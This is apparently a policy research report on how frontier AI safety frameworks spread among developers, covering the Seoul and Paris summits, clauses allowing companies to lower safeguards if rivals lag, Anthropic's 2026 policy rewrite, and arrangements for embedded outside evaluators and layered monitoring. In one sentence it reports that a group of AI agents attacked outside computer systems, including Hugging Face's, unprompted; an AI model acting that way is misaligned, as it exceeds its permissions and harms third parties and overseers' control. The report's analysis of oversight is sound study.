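Four days later, on the opening day of the Seoul summit, the UK Government announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nvidia, Magic, Minimax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February 2025, which MLex (2025) reported as a last-minute addition before the Paris summit.

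Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the number of companies with a frontier safety framework had more than doubled that year. All of this growth happened in the first few months. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and its list had the same twelve in December.

### How many had gone before

A company that publishes after three others can't have been waiting for four, so its threshold was at most the number of companies that published before it. The table gives this number for each company. The last column counts only frameworks that were at least two months old when the company published, to allow for the time it needed to prepare its own. Outside events are in italics.

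| Date | Publisher or outside event | Earlier publishers | At least two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 |
| 21 May 2024 | *Seoul commitments, sixteen signers* | | |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Mid-2024 | Magic | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Early February 2025 | Meta | 5 | 5 |
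| February 2025 | G42 | 6 | 5 |
| February 2025 | Cohere | 7 | 5 |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | 8 | 5 |
| February 2025 | Amazon | 9 | 5 |
| 7 February 2025 | *Four more companies sign the commitments* | | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | *Paris summit* | | |
| February 2025 | xAI (draft) | 10 | 5 |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | 11 | 5 |
| July 2025 | *Final EU Code of Practice* | | |
| September 2025 | *California enacts SB 53* | | |
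| December 2025 | *New York enacts the RAISE Act* | | |
| 2026 | *Illinois approves SB 315* | | |

The companies that published in February 2025 appear in the order of METR's list, and some of them published within days of one another. Magic's position is uncertain because METR lists it just before Naver, and Naver's framework has two dates. Naver (2024) gives 17 June as the date of first publication, but the version on Naver's English-language technology blog is dated 7 August.

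The third column would rise by one at each step for any list of companies in order, so the last column is more informative. If all twelve companies were responding to frameworks they had already read, none needed more than five. Five is 23 percent of the twenty-two companies in the two groups of developers, which is close to the tipping point in the naming game. But five is only an upper limit, because some of the seven companies that published in 2025 may have had a threshold of one or two, and others may not have been following anyone.

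A company has some reason to wait for its rivals before adopting protections. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that one company's protections achieve less if other companies don't have comparable ones. A malicious user who can't get help with a weapon from one model can try another.

These estimates could be too low, because a company may have been responding to a framework that was not yet public. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum with the first three publishers, and may have known about one another's drafts.

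### The Paris deadline

Five companies had published frameworks by August 2024. No other company did for about six months, and then seven more published, all within a few weeks of a deadline. If those seven had been waiting for a fifth publisher, each would have started writing that summer and finished at its own pace, and some would probably have published in the autumn.

All seven had also signed the Seoul commitments, although Nvidia did so only days before the summit. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) noted that Meta had not acted entirely at its own discretion, because it had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

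Google DeepMind, which had adopted a framework nine months earlier, released an updated version on 4 February 2025, in the same week that Meta published its first. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) linked the update to the coming summit. A threshold model explains why a company adopts a framework but not why an earlier adopter would publish a revision that week, whereas the summit explains both.

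But the deadline can't explain all twelve frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the Seoul commitments existed, and Magic published about six months before it signed them. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit. The post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* includes speculation that the company rushed to have something ready.

Naver is a mixed case. It published its framework less than four weeks after signing, almost eight months before it had to. In the Korean text, Naver said it was developing the policy in line with the global trend. This is unusually direct evidence of imitation, but the trend could have been the summit, the frameworks of Naver's competitors or both. In its press release, Naver also connected the framework to a plan to export "Sovereign AI", meaning systems that fit a country's own language and culture.

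### A rough test of contagion

No published study appears to have fitted a contagion model to the spread of frameworks. The closest work is about other technologies. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates firms that adopt a digital technology after seeing how well it works for others. It finds that a small minority of firms with low thresholds can start a cascade, especially if they are central in the network. The paper does not calibrate the model to any industry and describes it as an explanation of a mechanism, not a forecast.

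A simple calculation gives some idea of what such a study would find. Suppose frameworks spread among the twenty-two companies by simple contagion, meaning that each published framework raises every remaining company's chance of publishing in a given month by the same amount.

Four companies followed Anthropic between September 2023 and January 2025. If Magic published in July 2024, that rate of adoption implies that each existing framework added about 0.4 percentage points to the monthly chance that a company without one would publish its own. That chance would be about 2 percent with five frameworks and about 5 percent with twelve. The table compares this prediction with what happened next.

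| Period | Frameworks at the start | Companies without one | New frameworks predicted | New frameworks published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2025 | 5 | 17 | Fewer than 1 | 7 |
| April to December 2025 | 12 | 10 | About 4 | 0 |

The model predicts far too few frameworks before the deadline and too many after it. Under its assumptions, there was about a 1 percent chance that none of the ten remaining companies would publish one between April and December 2025.

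These figures rest on only four adoptions, and the calculation treats all companies as equally easy to influence. A complex contagion could fit the same dates if seven companies had thresholds of about five and the other ten had thresholds above twelve or would never publish. But a researcher would have to choose those thresholds after seeing the dates, whereas the deadline, which also explains the timing, was public nine months in advance.

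By March 2025, twelve of the twenty-two companies, or 55 percent, had published a framework, including nearly all the best-known American developers. Adoption then stalled. If there was a critical mass below 55 percent, reaching it was not enough to bring in the rest.

### The signers that didn't publish

All sixteen original signers had the same deadline. Thirteen of them had no framework when they signed, and seven of those thirteen had published one by March 2025. The other six were Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, plus IBM and Samsung, whose documents are hard to classify. Two of the four later signers, Minimax and 01.AI, had also not published one. A deadline was therefore enough to get about half of the companies without a framework to publish one.

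Companies that failed to keep the Seoul commitments faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. Like the early Responsible Care programme in the chemical industry, the commitments had no procedure for expelling or fining a company. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an outside tracker that graded how well companies had kept the commitments. Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers a C or worse.

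METR's December 2025 list named six signers with no framework. Public records show little change in their position since then.

| Company | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Mistral | No published framework by June 2026; signed another safety pledge in November 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No published framework by June 2026 |
| Minimax | No later check of its framework; included in an October 2026 report on Chinese companies' safety results |
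| 01.AI | No later check |
| Inflection | No later check |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No later check |

Mistral signed a new pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies promised to have mechanisms for shutting systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

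Mistral may have a private framework. In 2025 it signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. A company can do this without publishing the full document. If Mistral has submitted a framework privately, it has adopted the practice but would not be included in a count of published frameworks.

A safety framework may have become less relevant to Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft, and to 01.AI, which has largely stopped training the biggest models. Neither company is a good test of whether a frontier developer can resist pressure from its rivals.

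Zhipu and Minimax are better tests, because both still release competitive models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released since 2021 by nine Chinese developers, including these two. Only 31 releases had safety results that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine had them at or before launch. The companies may have done more testing privately, but publishing so little suggests that developers without a framework lack more than the document itself.

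None of the three Chinese signers has published a framework, and neither has Alibaba or DeepSeek. This fits the idea that Chinese companies mainly watch one another, but it is also consistent with customers and officials in China never having asked for a framework. If one of the five companies published one and others followed without a new Chinese rule or deadline, the case for contagion within the group would be much stronger.

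### Did companies expect a law?

Companies often act before a law requires them to, so a statute could have prompted adoptions that came before it. The most plausible case is the EU, which enacted its AI Act in mid-2024. By November of that year, drafts of the accompanying Code of Practice called for safety frameworks. A company preparing to comply could have decided to publish its framework at the Paris summit and get credit for it.

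The expectation of American regulation is a less likely cause of the February cluster. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required large developers to have a written safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and opposed such rules from the start. Seven companies published their frameworks just after American regulation had become less likely. If they had been acting mainly because they expected it, adoption should have slowed.

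California's later law, SB 53, was also unlikely to cover two of the companies, Cohere and Magic. It requires frameworks from developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, and both companies' revenue was far below that. The requirement therefore can't explain why they published frameworks, though they could have expected customers or other governments to ask for something similar.

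Even among large companies, it is unclear how many the law directly covers. CSIS noted that, by public estimates in May 2026, only three models exceeded the law's limit of 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These estimates could be wrong, since companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. A developer close to the limit may also prefer to comply. The EU's limit for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and about fifteen more models were between the two limits.

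By the time SB 53 passed in September 2025, the five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had all published frameworks. Few large developers still lacked one, so the law's effect should appear in how companies revise and follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found this pattern, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publishing or updating fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

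Naver also released version 2.0 of its framework in July 2026. Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported that the company now used a related review process for every service launch. South Korea's own AI law had taken effect that January, so legal pressure may have contributed there too.

California's SB 53 also makes adoption more stable. A covered company could once have dropped its framework quietly, but it must now keep some version of it and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework.

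### A race to the top

Anthropic hoped from the beginning that others would copy its framework. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and that this had motivated it to publish its own. The 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that its approach to managing risk should be "exportable". The company calls the wider strategy a race to the top. If a leading developer shows that it can be careful and still succeed, customers and staff will come to expect the same from its rivals, which then have to match it.

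Critics reply that this race is slow, since Meta published its framework about 17 months after Anthropic. They also argue that pressure to be safer does not guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. When a model annoys customers, its developer may promise a fix the same day, because the customers can go elsewhere. But hardly any customer would notice that a company had no framework for catastrophic risks.

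The dates support the critics who say the frameworks spread too slowly. Of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic, seven, including Meta, took about 17 months, which was also the median delay. AI models improved greatly in that time, and a dangerous one could have appeared long before most companies had said how they would respond.

But OpenAI took only three months and Google DeepMind eight. These were Anthropic's closest competitors, which the race to the top should affect first. OpenAI had announced in October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published, that it was writing a similar policy. The timing is consistent with direct influence.

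Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks may have had a common cause. The British government was advocating "responsible capability scaling" before it hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and it asked leading developers to describe their policies. METR was also promoting the idea to companies. OpenAI might still have written its framework without Anthropic's example, but it would have had no finished policy to compare with its own.

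The strongest version of the race-to-the-top argument includes indirect influence through governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework by the time governments asked sixteen companies in Seoul to do the same. Officials could point to these documents and ask why other companies had none. If those examples made the request possible, the first three publishers helped to cause the February 2025 cluster, even if none of the seven later companies would have followed them without a deadline.

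### How early frameworks influenced the law

The same indirect influence may extend to legislation. CSIS compared nine approaches to governing frontier AI, including six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. CSIS found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the more demanding ones had failed.

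The details of the bills support this, since the requirements that became law in New York and California were close to what the leading companies already did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which companies strongly opposed, and none of the newer state bills includes it. Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluations but removed the requirement before their bills became law.

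*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that California's SB 53 inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois. Laws can spread between states much as practices spread between companies. Influence may therefore have spread from Anthropic's policy to the other early frameworks, then to California's law, and then to other states and the companies they regulate.

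CSIS prefers a less linear account, which it calls coevolution. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on the different texts at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group working on the EU Code. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 supplied an influential definition of frontier models based on computing power. These people and documents could have led to similar laws even if Anthropic had never published its policy.

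The similarity of the final texts is consistent with both accounts, but legislative drafts could help decide between them. If early drafts borrowed specific definitions from company frameworks, direct influence would be likely. If legislators had settled on the main requirements before the frameworks appeared, the companies' example would have mattered less.

Indirect influence can be bad for safety, because if legislators mostly require what companies already do, a weak early practice can become the legal standard. The shutdown and outside-evaluation requirements were dropped because companies had not accepted them. Illinois's SB 315 does require third-party evaluation, which shows that a legislature can go beyond common practice, but Illinois is the only one of the three states with such laws to have done so on this point.

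A model of critical mass would have to include legislators as actors with thresholds of their own. A legislature might require frameworks once three companies had shown that they were feasible, and its law could then bind companies that would not have adopted one however many of their rivals did. Prompting such a law could take far fewer early adopters than companies would need to persuade one another. But the law would apply only within its jurisdiction.

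### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in March 2025 and again in December, checking each for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The totals show how the frameworks of early and late publishers changed.

| Publishers | Elements in March 2025 | Elements in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The five that published by August 2024 | 39 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
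| The seven that published in 2025 | 45 of 63 | 50 of 63 |

The later group had fewer elements on average but moved closer to the earlier one. For instance, Nvidia gained conditions for halting development, and xAI gained conditions for halting deployment. Companies may have copied their rivals or prepared for the laws in Europe and California. METR could also have interpreted some passages differently the second time.

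The comparison favours the earliest publishers, because METR took its list of nine elements from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three naturally had all nine. Among the later companies that published for the same deadline, Meta, Microsoft and G42 also had all nine, while Cohere had only four. This doesn't match the simple pattern that Tolbert and Zucker proposed for American cities, in which early adopters are serious and late ones want to look respectable.

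The number of elements in a framework is a poor measure of how strong they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used a much stricter test, with 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, while a company that combined its peers' best practices could reach 54 percent, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling". The table breaks down the gap between these two scores.

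| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Risk treatment | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Risk identification | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17 percent | 39 percent |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is evidence that companies did not learn thoroughly from one another. Every framework is public, so a developer could adopt its rivals' best commitments without inventing anything, yet the typical company had taken up only about a third of what was available. Developers seem to have copied the idea of having a framework far more readily than the most demanding parts of one.

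The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a role similar to a chief risk officer in any detail. Companies may be avoiding these commitments because an independent officer or auditor could delay a profitable release and cost them money. That is more likely than a lack of knowledge, since they could borrow decades-old methods such as internal audit from other industries.

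These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. Scoring some criteria also required judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standard audits.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks after publishing them. The scoring study found several revisions that made commitments less specific or less demanding without a clear explanation, and Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. The number of companies with published frameworks would still be twelve after these changes. To detect a reverse cascade, researchers would have to compare successive versions and check whether one company weakened its commitments before another did.

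The scoring study found that several companies' frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible, which makes such a cascade possible. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second company's model appears to add less risk, so the second company can release it without breaking its framework.

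## What companies say they will do if rivals do not follow

A company's threshold is normally hidden until the company acts, but several developers have partly revealed theirs by stating in their safety frameworks what they would do if a rival took fewer precautions. These clauses are direct evidence about thresholds, but they are also self-serving, because a company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard has a good reason to argue that the safeguard is pointless if its rivals don't adopt it.

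### Permission to lower safeguards

In the first framework, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Carelessness by an ordinary competitor would not qualify, and even in an emergency Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules. Anthropic said in a footnote that it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own added, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

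The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception from something like a rogue state to any careless rival at the frontier. Under the wording in use by May 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate them.

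Google DeepMind took a similar position in its updated framework of February 2025. It presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies had them. It added that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what the others did.

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has the most conditions. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Because this last condition is relative to the rival, OpenAI could lower its safeguards again if the rival did. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including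 from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose.

The dates suggest that the escape clause spread from Anthropic to its two closest competitors within about six months, but all three could have taken it from METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky quotes advice that METR published in 2023, when he was helping it develop the idea of these policies. METR suggested that a company might continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe.

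### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that general promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

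In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three obstacles to keeping the old policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model was dangerous, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was not currently possible.

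Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people who have basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections and expected these to meet its recommendation for the industry.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all companies and what it plans to do itself is much wider for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that every company with such a model secure it against even state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, improve its red-teaming and publish the results.

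The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. The policy therefore keeps the reasoning behind the old escape clause but adds a formal procedure.

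An appendix lists three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | To make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it can make the case or loses its lead |
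| All competitors at this level, or close to it, can make such a case | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic kept all three promises in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. By then it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Anthropic (2026) says it had always been free to do so.

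### Starting high or starting low

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund and published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a change in the level of safeguards Anthropic starts from. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level and could lower it if others lagged. It now starts lower and adds stronger safeguards if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

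Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each is willing to have strong safeguards as long as the other does, so each has a threshold of one. If both start with strong safeguards, neither has a reason to lower them, and if both start with weak ones, neither has a reason to raise them. Both situations are stable, so the outcome depends on where the companies start, even though their preferences are the same in each case.

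The table adds a third company, C, which always has weak safeguards.

| Companies at the frontier | Start strong, may weaken if any rival is weak | Start weak, strengthen if all rivals are strong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both stay strong | Both stay weak |
| A, B and C | Both may weaken | Both stay weak |

With C in the race, the old rule protects much less than it seems to. The change in starting point therefore matters most if every frontier company would accept strong safeguards as long as the others did. If one company would refuse them no matter what the others did, A and B could end up with weak safeguards under either rule.

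Anthropic's promise about having a clear lead offers one way to break the deadlock. If A made that promise and pulled far ahead, it would have to contain the risk. If it then kept its safeguards while B caught up, B's condition would be met. But A's promise lapses once it loses its lead, which is when B would need to see the safeguards still in place.

A and B could also agree to move together, like the homeowners who each promise to pay if everyone else does. Anthropic's second promise is weaker than such an agreement because it requires strong evidence that competitors can already show their models are safe. Two companies that both set this condition could each wait for the other to go first.

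The third promise can take effect without every company acting, since one competitor is enough to trigger it. Suppose company A develops a cheap filter for questions about weapons and company B finds a cheap way to spot stolen passwords. If each copies the other, both have two safeguards. Cheap safeguards could therefore spread by simple contagion, while companies waited for every competitor before adopting the most expensive ones.

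### How much the clauses reveal about thresholds

None of these companies says how many rivals it would take to change its mind. Anthropic's wording implies either one competitor or all of them, but it doesn't list the companies that count. "All competitors" could mean two companies if only two others can build a highly capable model, or eleven if all the frontier developers can. Terms such as "strong evidence" and "comparable" also leave the company to judge whether its condition has been met.

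That judgement would be hard even for an honest company. Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic knows little about its competitors' safeguards or the models they use internally. A rival could meet Anthropic's condition without Anthropic finding out.

The clauses are fairly good evidence that companies' thresholds for the most expensive safeguards are above zero. A company that admits it might lower its protection draws criticism, as OpenAI did, so it has little reason to say so if it isn't true. The clauses are much weaker evidence that a company would raise its protection if its rivals did, because a company that never intended to pay for a safeguard could write the same clause and blame others indefinitely. Researchers would need to find a case in which competitors clearly met the condition and check whether the company kept its promise.

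A reader of Anthropic's 2023 policy could reasonably have concluded that the company would pause whatever ordinary competitors did, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Yet Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the threshold implied in 2023 was wrong from the start, and the conditions published in 2026 may be no more reliable.

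### The argument over the rewrite

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the rewrite, defends it as an improvement, not a reluctant concession. He thinks the old policy distorted the company's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, perhaps for years, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

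He also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy pushed many departments to cooperate on making models harder to jailbreak, and he thinks Anthropic achieved more than it otherwise would have. Protection against state hackers was so far out of reach that the policy produced little useful planning for it.

Karnofsky disputes the suggestion that a pause would warn the world, arguing that the evidence is too ambiguous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still couldn't show convincingly that the risk was high. A company that paused because of such evidence might look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

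Karnofsky argues that AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because some of those close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a rival's restraint. To rule the dilemma out, he would need to show that these companies would reject even a pause that bound everyone. If they would reject it, promises that depend on their cooperation could never take effect, and only a law could restrain them. He describes Anthropic's promises about competitors as a signal of its intentions, with little potential for good or harm.

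Critics object mainly that people had relied on the old policy. One critic, replying to Karnofsky's post, wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. This critic had long considered the security goals impossible and recalled employees dismissing the warning. Karnofsky and the critic therefore agree that Anthropic couldn't have met the goals in time, but the critic considers abandoning them a broken promise. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

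Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they already doubted that it would ever pause. They would rather the company be open about this than make a promise it wouldn't keep, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protections. They object that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work and that it could have made more promises without conditions, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

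### Whether other companies followed

Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, so the rewritten policy could plausibly influence them too. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, especially on pausing, without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

The earlier example of twelve developers shows what such a reversal might look like. Their thresholds were 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and all twelve adopted the practice after a customer persuaded one of the threshold-3 developers to join the first two. Suppose one of the two developers with a threshold of 0 now drops the practice for reasons of its own. Each remaining adopter still sees ten others, which is enough to keep them all. If the second threshold-0 developer also leaves, each of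 the remaining ten sees only nine others. The developer with a threshold of 10 then drops out, followed by the one with a threshold of 9, and so on until no adopters are left.

When one company withdraws and no others follow, it can mean either that companies ignore one another or that one more withdrawal would lead the rest to withdraw too. This makes the months after Anthropic's rewrite hard to interpret.

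OpenAI has shown no clear sign of following. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European rules, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August it applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's highest level of danger for cyberattacks. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's permission to lower safeguards came ten months before the rewrite, so it can't be a response to it.

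Leading American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which also suggests no general retreat. But a fuller framework can still contain weaker promises, and developers might have retreated if there had been no deadlines.

The law may also protect safety promises less than it appears to. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe how they meet their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. A company could probably weaken a voluntary promise that exceeds its legal duties without breaking the law. A reversal would therefore show up first in the most demanding promises, such as those to stop developing a model.

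## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, September to December 2026

The most precisely dated case of AI developers responding to one another began on Saturday 12 September 2026. That morning, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. He also called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same.

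Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. His plan had three steps. First, embedded evaluators would check whether companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own.

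### Nine hours on a Saturday

The leaders of three rival developers responded the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the time and wording of each response.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | Response | Promise to host evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published the essay | Yes |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
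| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Yes |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | Nothing specific |

Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay in general terms, which committed them to very little. In total, four companies gave endorsements, but only two made promises that someone could later check.

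Others counted more calls for embedded evaluation. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites posts by all four men and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as such calls. The signatories wanted companies to admit several independent organisations and protect them from retaliation. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and to be free to publish, apart from limited redactions. Four days later OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

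On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: model monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

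The accord raised the number of companies that had promised some kind of outside assessment from two to six, half of the twelve frontier developers. But the new promises were weaker, because a company can satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor who never gets a desk, a badge or an internal account.

### The terms of access

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after its promise, that a METR team had started work. Its six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

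OpenAI took 65 days to publish *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which appeared on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are clearest.

| Company and evaluator | Who is admitted | For how long | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six METR staff | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them |
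| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six Apollo staff | Four months | Apollo publishes two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Six weeks from early December | Transluce has editorial control. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

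OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

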